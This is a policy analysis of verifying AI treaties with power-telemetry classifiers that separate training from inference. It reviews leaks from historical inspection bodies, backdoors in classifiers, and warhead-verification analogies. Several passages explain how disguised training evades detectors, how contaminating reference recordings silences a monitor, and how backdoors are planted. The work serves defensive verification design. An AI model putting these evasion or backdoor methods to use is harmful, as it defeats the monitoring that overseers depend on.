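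It is less clear how much two versions of the classifier can differ when they measure the same physical process. Training will have the same three phases next month. Kimpson found that the power signature of one kind of inference stayed stable over five days of recording. Two accurate classifiers will probably draw the line between training and inference in much the same place.

The holder can vary the threshold very little. In one of Kimpson's tests, with a complete set of reference recordings, permitted work scored between 0.39 and 0.68 and other work between 0.66 and 0.71. A threshold far from that overlap will either miss a lot of the other work or raise constant false alarms. The holder could easily grow a new forest from the same recordings with different random choices, but its verdicts would probably be very similar to the old forest's.

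New examples of disguise help more. Gargiulo and Kulp's first classifier caught the hardest disguise 30–74% of the time before it had trained on any disguises, and 48–88% after it had trained on the other three. When the training included the hardest disguise, applied to other AI models, the rate was 86–100%. They conclude that the main problem is the novelty of the disguise, and that the choice of AI model matters much less. So a new version is likely to be most useful when its builders have discovered new disguises since the last one, and they can't count on doing that every week.

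Looking for something new in the signal helped most. When Gargiulo and Kulp added to the first classifier a rule for spotting the optimizer update, without retraining, detection of the hardest disguise rose from 30–74% to 90–100%. They had tailored the rule to that disguise, but the result suggests that a treaty should rotate what it measures as well as the trees. Inspectors could rely on chip counters in one period, current probes in the next and the building's meter throughout, and a state would need a disguise that worked on all of them at once. Nobody has tested the three kinds of detector against the same run.

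Retesting archived telemetry with later classifiers makes rotation more useful. A state that trains secretly in March has to evade March's classifier and, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* and Cankaya both argue, also risk detection by later versions. Reading or stealing a classifier lets the state practice evading it, but not later versions that nobody has built yet.

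## Can an international body keep a secret from its strongest members?

An international agency that held a classifier's parameters would have to hide them from the United States, China and other states with very capable intelligence services. These are also the states it would most need to inspect. Supporters of an agency expect strict rules and isolated machines to keep the parameters secret, while sceptics expect the strongest members to obtain them anyway.

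No international agency has held the secret parameters of an AI workload classifier, so the evidence has to come from other organisations that keep secrets. Governments and companies have obtained those secrets through staff on loan, rigged equipment, hacking and employees who changed jobs. Most of the organisations survived, but they usually discovered the breach late. The theft of a classifier would be especially hard to notice, because the thief's data centres would look compliant.

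### Staff on loan from governments

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and long-range missile weapons. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and much of its equipment. Iraq used its security units to hide weapons, so the inspectors wanted to listen to those units' radios. According to Time, Scott Ritter, an UNSCOM inspector and former US Marine, persuaded Israel's Mossad to supply scanners, which inspectors carried around Iraq in backpacks. By the end of 1997, UNSCOM's leaders thought this had become too dangerous, and the scanners were also picking up a flood of material. Vest and Madsen (1999) write that the US government took control of the commission's intelligence work in spring 1998, if not earlier.

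In January 1999, the Washington Post reported that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had what he considered convincing evidence that the inspectors had helped collect intelligence that Washington used in its efforts to undermine the Iraqi government (Gellman, 1999). The next day, US officials admitted receiving intelligence from the inspectors but called it a byproduct of the inspectors' mission (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*).

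A second, more damaging article by Gellman (1999), published on 2 March, reported that US intelligence services had placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM teams for three years without telling the commission. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the American technicians who installed and ran the equipment had hidden antennas in it to pick up microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders. This had nothing to do with finding banned weapons. In CBS News's *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but he wouldn't discuss whether UNSCOM knew. The reports relied on unnamed officials and classified documents, so parts of the story remain uncertain.

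UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq never let them back. Arms Control Today wrote that the spying reports might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility, while Vest and Madsen write that they did. Vest and Madsen add that other countries, notably France and Russia, also used inspectors as spies. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission that employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them.

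The United States used UNSCOM to learn Iraq's secrets, not the commission's own, but a new AI agency would depend on its members as UNSCOM did. Most people who know how large training clusters behave work in a few countries, and the agency would probably have to borrow some of them. An engineer on loan who helped build the classifier could take home what they learned.

Inspected states would also worry about what else the agency's probes were collecting. The War on the Rocks article on AI verification imagines a technical secretariat, governed jointly by the parties, in which each inspected party would check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed instead of relying on inspectors' promises to ignore anything else they see. The article calls the idea that this can work against a state adversary conjecture. The Security Council's remedy, direct employment, changes who pays the inspectors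 but can't guarantee their loyalty.

### Equipment from a trusted supplier

Crypto AG, a company in the Swiss town of Zug, sold encryption machines to governments. According to Swissinfo, it had customers in more than 100 countries and traded on Switzerland's reputation for neutrality. From 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned the company. The two agencies had many of the machines modified so that they could break the codes. Customers including Iran, India and Pakistan ran the machines in their own buildings with their own keys, and the CIA could still read their messages.

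Some customers became suspicious long before they had proof. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman in 1992 and held him for nine months. The full story appeared only in February 2020, when the Washington Post and the broadcasters SRF and ZDF published details from a secret history of the operation. By then Crypto's owners had liquidated the company, so it could not be reformed. Customers could only replace their machines, without knowing what the CIA had read.

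The Swiss parliament's inquiry found that Switzerland, the neutral host, had also benefited. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates the inquiry's summary, Swiss foreign intelligence had known who owned the company since 1993. It used this knowledge to decrypt other countries' messages and did not inform the responsible minister. A Swiss government document dates the defence minister's first briefing to August 2019, 26 years later.

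If a treaty splits the classifier's key between several holders, they could repeat the customers' mistake by all keeping their shares in tamper-resistant modules from one respected company, in a country that none of them considers an enemy. Each holder's staff would guard its own device without knowing that the manufacturer could read every share.

### Hackers working for a member state

Four Russians with diplomatic passports landed in Amsterdam on 10 April 2018. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague* identifies them as officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence. Three days later they parked a rented car at a hotel beside the headquarters of the OPCW, of which Russia is a member. The boot held equipment for breaking into the organisation's Wi-Fi and capturing its users' login details, with the antenna under a jacket. OPCW inspectors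 and laboratories were then investigating the poisoning of a former GRU officer in Britain.

The men got nothing. Dutch military intelligence had noticed them on 11 April through its regular counter-intelligence work. Information from a partner service helped it work out that they were preparing to hack a nearby network, and it escorted them out of the country on the day they switched on the equipment. The Dutch government made the case public in October because it thought exposing the GRU's methods would make them harder to use again. Russia denied the accusations.

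This is the best result in the record, and the host country's counter-intelligence service achieved it. An AI agency would need a host as capable and as willing to act. The Netherlands had strong reason to stop Russian spies, while Swiss intelligence had less reason to expose the owners of Crypto AG because it was benefiting from them.

In 2016, hackers broke into an account in the database of the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sets the rules for drug testing in sport. WADA had created the account for the Rio Olympics and given the International Olympic Committee control of it. According to WADA's statements in the International Paralympic Committee's *WADA updates on cyber security breach* (2016), the hackers sent deceptive emails to staff at both organisations to get their passwords. Using one user's credentials, an intruder entered the account several times between 25 August and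 12 September and copied records of athletes who had permission to take otherwise banned medicines.

WADA learned of the breach on 13 September, when a group calling itself Fancy Bear began publishing the records. It shut down all the Rio logins that day, stopped users from resetting their own passwords and hired a security firm. It also found that some of the published data didn't match its database.

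In 2018 American prosecutors charged seven GRU officers over this and other break-ins, including the attempt at the OPCW. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* describes the campaign as retaliation for investigations into Russia's doping programme. Prosecutors allege that the group published private information about some 250 athletes, altered some documents and contacted about 186 reporters. No court has tried the officers.

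The records from the Rio account were medical data, which would not help anyone pass a drug test. A later theft came closer to detection criteria. According to the charges, the hackers broke into the world athletics and football federations in December 2016 and January 2017 and took anti-doping strategies and information about testing procedures from the computers of the top anti-doping officials. The Justice Department did not allege in its announcement that anyone used this material to avoid a test.

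An AI agency could expect similar attacks on its reputation. A state that had been caught could publish an altered version of the classifier as proof of bias. If the agency had already published a cryptographic commitment to the real parameters, it could expose the forgery.

### Inspectors who join the inspected

The closest parallel to a leaked classifier comes from accounting. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audits of companies on American stock markets. It keeps its method for choosing audits secret, and doesn't reveal which ones it will inspect until it notifies the firm. In its 2013 inspections it found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it examined, or 46%, up from 34% the year before. KPMG responded partly by hiring one of the people who had inspected it.

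In April 2015, a PCAOB associate director copied confidential files just before moving to KPMG, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), a settlement order in which KPMG admitted the facts. The files included the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year, the focus of each inspection and all the criteria for choosing the audits. Senior partners asked for the list within days of his arrival. He also passed the criteria to a consultant KPMG had hired to predict the next year's inspections.

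The 2015 list was of limited use to KPMG, which had already locked its working papers for all but two of the audits. The next list arrived earlier. In March 2016 a PCAOB inspections leader, angry at missing a promotion, phoned a former colleague who now worked at KPMG and read out the names of 13 clients. The former colleague had sent KPMG confidential information in 2015, while she still worked for the regulator. KPMG had issued its reports on the 13 companies, but the files were still open because its rules gave staff 45 days to finish them. Head-office staff reviewed the papers for seven banks on the list and proposed changes.

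KPMG's inspection results improved so much that one partner worried about explaining a relapse if the leaks stopped. The PCAOB did not criticise how KPMG's auditors had checked banks' allowances for bad loans, usually a weak point, and it singled out two of the doctored audits as unusually good. After learning of the leak, it inspected audits of ten other banks and found deficiencies in this area in six. The comparison is rough because the banks were different, but it is rare evidence of how much an inspected organisation gains from a leak.

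In early 2017 the same inspector passed on a list of 47 audits, this time while those audits were still under way. The scheme ended that February after a colleague warned a KPMG partner about a coming inspection and she became suspicious. Others at the firm reported her concerns to its management, and the PCAOB learned of the leak from KPMG after it had gone on for about 22 months.

KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its staff on training exams. It now locks electronic working papers within two business days. PCAOB (2022) announced a $100,000 fine for KPMG's former vice chair of audit for failing to supervise the people involved.

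An AI agency would be vulnerable in the same way, because the obvious next job for its engineers is at a company or government that it inspects. Its staff might not need to copy anything, because a phone call is long enough to pass on thirteen names, or a classifier's alarm threshold and a short description of its most important features.

### The disputed case of Iran and the IAEA

Iran and the IAEA each accuse the other of misusing confidential information, but the evidence that Iran obtained agency secrets is stronger. *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* (Norman and Rasmussen, 2022) describes Iranian documents that Israeli intelligence acquired in 2018. In them, Iranian officials annotated confidential IAEA reports obtained between 2004 and 2006, discussed falsifying company records and cleaning up sites before inspectors arrived, and credited "intelligence methods"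 for getting the reports.

Israel supplied the papers, and it had an interest in making Iran look dishonest. But the IAEA later made a similar claim itself. On 31 May 2025 it reported to its member states that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, repeated the charge publicly on 9 June, as Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* reports. Iran's mission in Vienna sent the agency a note contesting the May report.

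Iran's counter-accusation came the next day, when TASS relayed a report from Iran's Fars news agency. In it, an Iranian intelligence source accused the IAEA of secretly passing Iran's confidential letters to Israel. The source also claimed that the agency had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. Iranian outlets then published documents that they said came from Israeli archives. Iran International, an opposition broadcaster based abroad, describes a 2016 letter in which Israel's ambassador to the IAEA apparently asked Grossi for a meeting, and emails between the ambassador and an academic about panel discussions. In 2016, Grossi was Argentina's ambassador in Vienna and did not yet run the agency.

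A request for a meeting isn't evidence that anyone handed over secrets. Iran may still have obtained some genuine Israeli files. The New Arab's *Information obtained by Iran 'seem to refer' to Israeli nuclear research site* quotes Grossi as saying that the material "seems to refer" to an Israeli nuclear research centre that the IAEA monitors. Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog* reports that Iran's intelligence minister later accused Israel of spying on Grossi and his family. If he is right, Israel could have read agency correspondence without anyone at the IAEA giving it away.

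In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for breaking its non-proliferation obligations. Iran's foreign ministry responded by calling the agency complicit in preparing a war, according to Shafaq News' *Tehran* (2026). On 6 November the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation again accused Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026).

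Iran has published no proof that IAEA staff shared a letter, but the IAEA can't prove that none of them ever did. An AI agency accused of helping a rival would have the same problem even if it had kept every secret. A tamper-evident record of who opened which files would narrow the dispute, though it would not show whether someone had repeated what they read.

### How much the record proves

All these cases became public because something went wrong. Nobody writes a report when an agency keeps a secret, so the cases can't show how often agencies fail. The IAEA has inspected nuclear sites for more than six decades, and the OPCW has inspected chemical sites since 1997. Both presumably hold many secrets that no government has stolen.

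However, the lack of a scandal doesn't show that a secret is safe. Until 2020 most of Crypto's customers could have described their encryption as a success. The time it took for leaks to emerge is probably more informative than the number of leaks:

| Case | What got out | Time until it became known | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM | Iraqi military communications | About 3 years | Officials talked to reporters |
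| Crypto AG | Governments' encrypted messages | 50 years | Reporters obtained a secret history |
| WADA | Athletes' medical records | 19 days | The hackers published them |
| PCAOB | Inspection lists and selection criteria | 22 months | A KPMG partner became suspicious |
| IAEA reports on Iran | What inspectors knew and suspected | At least 16 years | Israel took Iran's files and showed them to reporters |

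None of these organisations is publicly known to have found its leak by checking its own systems. Only the leak at WADA was discovered quickly, and the thieves there wanted publicity, whereas a state that stole a classifier's secret parameters would want to hide the theft.

Most of the lost information was about the people or states under inspection, and losing that harms them more than it harms the inspectors' methods. Only the PCAOB certainly lost its detection criteria, but the IAEA reports had a similar use, because Iran learned from them what to prepare for. In both cases the inspected party used the information to look better than it was. The PCAOB, though, is a national regulator that faced an accounting firm with three sources inside the agency, and a major intelligence service could do much more.

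Most of the institutions also kept working. The PCAOB could replace its compromised inspections, and WADA's testing programme continued. UNSCOM was the exception, and the member responsible was the one that had supported it most. This is a worrying precedent for an AI agency, which would depend heavily on the United States and China for money, chips and expertise.

An agency could probably keep a classifier secret from its strongest members for months, and perhaps for years. A treaty shouldn't depend on that secrecy for that long, because the agency may never learn that the secret has leaked.

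### Which leaks other designs would have stopped

The alternatives to a sole holder are split custody, rotation and a public method with short-lived secrets. Each would have blocked some of these leaks:

| Route | Split custody | Rotation | Public method, secret schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff on loan | Stops one person from taking the parameters | Helps only after the person leaves | Leaves only the schedule to take |
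| Shared supplier | Fails if the holders buy the same equipment | Fails, because the supplier can read every version | Leaves rigged sensors and random numbers |
| Hacking | Forces the attacker to break into several holders | Helps only once the intruder is out | Leaves only the schedule to steal |
| Career moves | Protects the parameters but not staff know-how | Helps unless a colleague who stays keeps leaking | Leaves only the schedule to leak |

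Split custody works best against hacking and ordinary theft. A hacker needed only one user's password to open the whole Rio account, but a hacker who broke into one holder of a split key would get only a useless piece of it. Split custody would have done less against UNSCOM's technicians, who hid antennas in the commission's equipment without needing any of its secrets. To prevent that, an agency has to let the inspected state examine the hardware.

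Regularly replacing the parameters helps against a thief who has lost access, but not against an employee who still has access and keeps leaking them. The PCAOB in effect changed its secret every year, since each year's inspections needed a new list, and KPMG obtained the lists three years in a row. If a classifier's parameters were replaced every quarter, a leak lasting 22 months would expose at least seven versions.

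The PCAOB case is more encouraging for a public method, as long as inspectors lock the evidence before anyone can learn what they will check. KPMG gained little from the 2015 list because it had already locked nearly all the papers, but it gained a great deal from the 2016 list because the papers were still open. Its move to a two-day deadline for locking papers removed most of that opportunity, even though the list was no better protected. If a treaty required the recordings to be sealed before lots were drawn, there would be no list to steal while the recordings could still be changed.

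The shared supplier is the hardest route to close. Suppose an inspected state has a 5% chance each year of obtaining any one other holder's share. Under a three-of-five rule, it already has its own share and has about a 1.4% chance of getting the two more it needs. Now suppose all five holders use modules from the same manufacturer, and the state has a 5% chance of secretly controlling that company. Its chance of reading the classifier rises to about 6%, which is higher than the 5% it would have against one holder with independent equipment.

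The holders need different suppliers as well as different nationalities. The United States and China could each build their own devices. Most smaller states brought in as neutral holders could not, and would have to buy them from one of the rivals or its allies. A treaty with seven holders might therefore have only two or three independent ones.

Secure multiparty computation lets states avoid shared equipment only if they can build their own servers. If everyone uses the same sealed machine, the FlexHEG design's paired processors and the dismantling of spare machines guard against hidden weaknesses, though examiners would have to know what to look for. Crypto AG's customers had its machines in their offices for decades, and most never found the weakness.

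A public classifier has no secret parameters for a dishonest supplier to steal, and each state can write its own copy of the program. But the inspectors still need random numbers to schedule their checks, and a supplier that had rigged the generator could predict every check. If each state contributes a number from its own generator, as in the coin-tossing procedure, the schedule stays unpredictable as long as at least one generator has not been rigged.

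A rigged probe could report ordinary inference while its maker's home country was training a model, and no method of guarding the parameters would reveal it. Inspectors could clamp two probes from rival manufacturers around the same cable and investigate whenever the readings disagreed.

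## Can a state trust a classifier it may not read?

A government that lets a secret classifier judge its data centres has to worry that the classifier might raise more false alarms on the government's own chips than on a rival's, or that its maker might have hidden a backdoor for obtaining false verdicts. Supporters of secrecy can reply that a state doesn't need the parameters because it can test the verdicts on work it knows. Such tests are good at finding bias but bad at finding backdoors, and reading the parameters doesn't always find backdoors either.

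### Bias that nobody planted

A classifier can treat two states differently without anyone intending it. Rahman and Tajdari trained versions of their classifier on one chip model each. Versions trained on a data-centre chip were more than 90% accurate on other data-centre chips, but versions trained on a consumer chip often fell below 50% on data-centre chips. Training on a mixture of chip models fixed this, though Nvidia made all nine. If one treaty party uses another manufacturer's chips, and the classifier's maker had few of those to record, the classifier will probably misjudge that party more often.

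The choice of training examples also matters. Gargiulo and Kulp published two forests, one trained on ordinary recordings and the other trained on recordings of disguised training runs as well. Kimpson ran both on his own recordings. The forest with the extra examples flagged every window in which the chip was only reading prompts for a permitted inference service. The ordinary forest flagged 2.4% of those windows, but it completely missed the best-hidden training run. A state that runs a lot of prompt reading would look like a constant violator under one forest and almost innocent under the other, even though the same two researchers made both in good faith.

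### Backdoors that survive inspection

Deliberate tampering is harder to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays a company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few details of any application so that the bank approves it. Under a treaty, the holder of such a key could slightly alter telemetry so that the classifier returns "not training". A backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient program can tell the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one.

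"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves, in two settings, that a maker can hide a backdoor in a classifier. One construction works on any classifier, including a random forest. The maker adds a small program that checks the input for a valid digital signature and overrides the verdict when it finds one. Only the holder of the signing key can produce such an input, so a tester who submits telemetry and reads verdicts has practically no chance of finding one. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), as nearly all cryptography does. However, someone who could read the program might well notice the signature checker, which has no legitimate purpose in a workload classifier.

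The other construction hides a backdoor even from a reader who has every parameter and all the training data. It applies to neural networks with one hidden layer whose weights come from random numbers. The maker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with those random numbers. For one type of network, finding the backdoor would require solving lattice problems, and the newest encryption standards also rely on the difficulty of such problems. For another type, it would require solving the planted clique problem, which involves finding a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph.

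These backdoors have weaknesses too. Their owner adds the same key to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also points out that in the lattice version an outsider can efficiently find altered inputs at least as good as the owner's.

Their own construction covers deep networks whose first layer compresses the input with fixed random weights and whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The owner can pair any input with a distant one that gets almost the same output, and nobody without the key can efficiently find such a pair. Even unlimited computing power would not reliably detect the tampering, because the honest and tampered weights are almost statistically identical. A cheating state would want something close to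 this, since it aims to make two different workloads look alike.

None of the proofs about fully visible parameters covers random forests, which Rahman and Tajdari used, as did Gargiulo and Kulp. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 proof requires a single-layer network with weights from a known random distribution. A state that could read a forest's trees would therefore have a reasonable chance of finding a backdoor. *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (2019) describes altering training data to plant backdoors in forests that detect network attacks, then pruning branches to remove them. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) covers a tool that can both plant a backdoor in a forest and search for one.

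Success isn't guaranteed, though. According to *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (2020), even deciding whether a group of trees can ever give a positive score is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

A backdoor in a treaty classifier also has to work through a sensor. If the inspectors own the probes, a cheating state has to make real chips produce the trigger, because it can't edit a file. Fewer and coarser readings leave less room for a trigger. Suppose a classifier used 16 readings and rounded each to one of eight levels. It would have 8¹⁶ possible inputs, about 281 trillion. That is 48 bits, too few for a digital signature, which needs several hundred. One secret combination of readings could still serve as the trigger, and a million random tests would have about a 1 in 280 million chance of hitting it. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier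 uses 166 features, which leaves far more room for a trigger.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, looked for ways to clean a classifier without first finding out whether it needs cleaning. They compare this to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Their approach comes from methods for correcting unreliable programs.

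Suppose a program adds numbers that wrap around at 100, but gets a random 15% of questions wrong. To find 40 + 31, the user picks a random number, say 57. The program works out 40 + 57, which is 97, and 31 − 57, which wraps to 74. It then adds 97 and 74, which wraps to 71. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, and a majority vote over 101 attempts is right about 99% of the time. This works even if the program always gets 40 + 31 wrong when asked directly.

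For a classifier, the user would ask about random inputs related to the one in question and combine the answers. The guarantee doesn't require the user to trust the classifier's maker or see the parameters. But it holds only if the true answers follow a simple pattern, such as a straight-line relationship or a shallow decision tree, and the user knows how inputs are distributed. The basic straight-line method magnifies errors. With 166 features, the classifier would have to be about 3,300 times as precise on ordinary inputs as the user needs the corrected answer to be. Nobody appears to have shown that chip telemetry meets these conditions.

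The 2022 paper considers simpler remedies. Extra training may not help, because a maker can build a network that further training leaves unchanged. Adding random noise to the inputs blocks small triggers, but a maker who knows how much noise to expect can design a larger trigger. The most useful suggestion for a treaty is to control how the parties make the classifier. They would check that the agreed training program ran correctly and draw its random numbers jointly, so that no party could choose them. This would stop a maker from tampering only with the random numbers, but it would not stop a party from supplying doctored recordings.

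### Two constants from an interested party

The best-known suspected case of rigged parameters involves a random-number generator. In 2006 the American standards agency NIST recommended four generators for making cryptographic keys. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, used two constants, P and Q, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explaining how it chose them. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that someone who had picked P and Q together could know a number linking them and use it to predict the generator's output.

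The real generator uses points on an elliptic curve, but the same trick works with ordinary numbers that wrap around at 23. Let Q be 5 and P be 10, and suppose the generator's hidden state is 7. It outputs 5⁷, which wraps to 17, and its next hidden state is 10⁷, which wraps to 14. The designer knows that P is Q cubed, because 5³ is 125, which wraps to 10. Cubing the output gives 17³ = 4,913, which wraps to 14, the next hidden state, so the designer can predict every later output. Anyone could find the 3 here by trial, but with full-size constants the search is infeasible.

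Press reports in 2013, based on documents from Edward Snowden, strengthened the suspicion that the NSA knew the linking number, which the agency has never confirmed. NIST dropped the generator in 2014. In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls, which used the generator with Juniper's own Q. Outside researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced that Q with another.

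Every user of Dual_EC_DRBG could read the whole program and both constants. They could suspect a backdoor but couldn't confirm it, because the evidence lay in how someone had picked the constants. If one party supplied a treaty classifier's parameters, the others would have the same problem, even if they could read the classifier. The parties can avoid this by generating random values jointly, and a commitment to the parameters would expose a later swap like the one in Juniper's firewalls.

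### A detector built from the state's own work

Kimpson's detector learns only from the inspected state's declared work, so its maker cannot add misleading examples of AI training. Each state's reference also comes from its own chips, which removes most of the bias from building a detector on someone else's hardware.

The program grows 500 trees that split the reference recordings at random. An unusual window takes fewer splits to separate from the others and gets a higher score. Kimpson then scored a separate set of permitted recordings and chose a threshold that 5% of them would exceed. The monitor raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows are above the threshold.

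With a complete reference, the monitor detected almost all hidden training. On his test day, Kimpson scored 188 bursts of hidden training, which lasted from five seconds to four minutes and alternated with declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a typical delay of three seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but this is weak evidence of how often it would do so in a real data centre, which would be busy most of the time. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It spent only 28.5 minutes generating answers, and none reading prompts. The monitor raised no alarms in those 28.5 minutes, which is still compatible with as many as 6.3 an hour at 95% confidence.

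This method moves the trust problem to the other side. The state no longer has to trust a maker's examples, but the inspectors have to trust recordings of work that the state controls. Kimpson tested what happens when those recordings are incomplete or when they contain training:

| Fault in the reference | Result | Alarms on permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| Idle time is missing altogether | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Almost constant |
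| The trees never saw idle time, but the threshold recordings include it | Misses all 188 bursts | None |
| 18 windows of training join the 340 that set the threshold | Misses the best-hidden run entirely | Fewer than before |
| Training makes up 7% of what the trees learn from | Misses an undisguised training run | Fewer than before |

Inspectors would notice the fault in the top row within minutes, but the other faults would leave the monitor quiet and apparently healthy. The 18 windows amount to 90 seconds of training in about half an hour of recordings. That is enough because the rule lets 5% of the reference exceed the threshold, so once training makes up 5% of the recordings, the threshold rises into the range of training scores. An honest technician could cause the idle-time fault in the second row by mistake.

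Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and make sure no training can run during it. They should record over several sessions, because signatures from one day fit other days poorly. They should also hold back some declared work to check for false alarms, and test the monitor with runs they know to be training.

Known training runs are a good test only if they resemble the disguised training that inspectors want to catch. The monitor that missed all 188 bursts flagged 0.17% of windows from undisguised training, so a single test run would have revealed the failure. The monitor with 18 contaminated windows still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training but missed the best-hidden run. Inspectors who tested it only with undisguised training would have concluded that it worked. They need test runs that look almost like permitted work, so they have to keep inventing disguises.

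These results come from one chip and one small model, and the threshold is unstable. It ranged from 0.545 to 0.641 when Kimpson resampled the recordings used to set it. A state contesting an alarm could fairly argue that a threshold set on a different half-hour of recordings might not have triggered the alarm.

### How warhead inspectors approached the problem

Kimpson compares the reference to a template in nuclear warhead verification. Past American and Russian treaties counted warheads through the missiles and bombers that carried them. Yan and Glaser explain in *Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2015) that a limit on all warheads would require inspectors to examine individual warheads without learning how they work.

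A template is a recorded measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as real, usually of the radiation that comes through its container. Inspectors compare every other warhead with it. In *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, Yan and Glaser say the most fundamental difficulty is proving that the template came from a real weapon. The proposed solution is to pick the warhead used for the template, called the "golden warhead", at random from missiles already on duty, since a state would take a serious risk by deploying dummies.

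AI inspectors can't use that answer directly. A chip that is serving real customers can also be training a model in secret, so choosing a working chip at random doesn't prove that its recording is free of secret training. Someone has to check what the chip is running during the recording, as Scher and Thiergart proposed.

#### Information barriers and duplicate machines

The radiation measurement would reveal the warhead's design, so engineers put an information barrier around it, a sealed computer that takes the measurement, compares it with the template and shows only a green or red light. The barrier can work with little data. The American TRIS system identifies warhead parts from 16 numbers, according to *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020).

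When a box checks a warhead without revealing it to the inspector, the host fears that the box will leak secrets, and the inspector fears a hidden trapdoor that makes the box pass a fake. Yan and Glaser call these doubts serious obstacles to using such systems. A sealed classifier machine raises the same doubts, but it hides the inspectors' parameters from the host.

To ease such fears, the parties could dismantle spare copies chosen at random, as they could with a classifier machine that they built together. Even with only two copies, a maker who rigged one at each of five inspections would have a 1 in 32 chance of escaping detection every time. The builders of an American system developed between 2005 and 2008 took a related precaution. They chose at random among ordinary commercial parts and bought them blind, so that a supplier could not know which ones to rig. Random selection can't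 reveal a design fault that every copy shares, though.

Examiners who dismantled a loaded classifier machine would see its secret parameters. The parties would therefore have to choose which machines to dismantle and which to use while all of them were blank, and load the parameters afterwards. This would show that the machine had not been rigged, but it would provide no evidence about the classifier.

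The same idea can extend to the parameters. In Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Alice wants to prove that two bags contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs to check. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob checks that the totals match.

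A classifier's holder could similarly train and seal ten classifiers, let the inspected states open nine, and put the tenth into service. The examiners would rerun each opened classifier's training with the recorded random numbers and check that it produced exactly the same trees, so they would not have to search for a backdoor that might be undetectable. If one of the ten were rigged, it would have a 10% chance of going into service. The drawback is serious, because the states would learn nine classifiers closely related to the secret one, along with the training recordings, and could use them to practise evading it.

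#### The zero-knowledge protocol

Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, proposed measuring warheads without ever recording the secret. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead and forms bubbles in simple detectors that contain no electronics. The inspection runs like this:

1. Both sides agree on the bubble count that every detector should show at the end, which is 1,000 in their simulation.
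2. The inspector names the angles and positions she wants to measure.
3. The host knows its own warhead, so it can predict the count at each position. If it expects 380, it preloads two detectors with about 620 bubbles each and covers them.
4. The inspector chooses which detector of each pair goes behind the template and which goes behind the warhead under test.
5. After the exposure, both detectors should show about 1,000.

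The host sets the hidden preloads and is the only side that knows them. The inspector reads only the final counts, which she could have predicted in advance if the host is honest. The preloads include the same random variation as a real measurement, so she learns nothing from the noise either.

Suppose the object under test is a fake that lets 430 neutrons through. The host could hide this by preloading one detector with 570, but only if the inspector put that detector behind the fake. The chance of catching the cheat is 50% in one round and 95% after five (Glaser 2015). In the simulation, Glaser and his co-authors replaced the tungsten in a test object with lead. With the test adjusted so that 5% of genuine objects failed and needed retesting, 60 to 65 detectors were enough to miss fewer than 1% of the fakes. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports that Sébastien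 Philippe of Princeton and colleagues later showed that the comparison works with real objects.

The abstract of the 2014 Nature paper *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* suggests that the technique could compare other confidential data without measuring them first. The technique would be hard to use for AI workloads because the host has to predict the measurement closely. A warhead barely changes between inspections, while the power draw of an inference service depends on what its customers ask for. The protocol also proves only that two things match, so it would not solve the problem of a contaminated reference.

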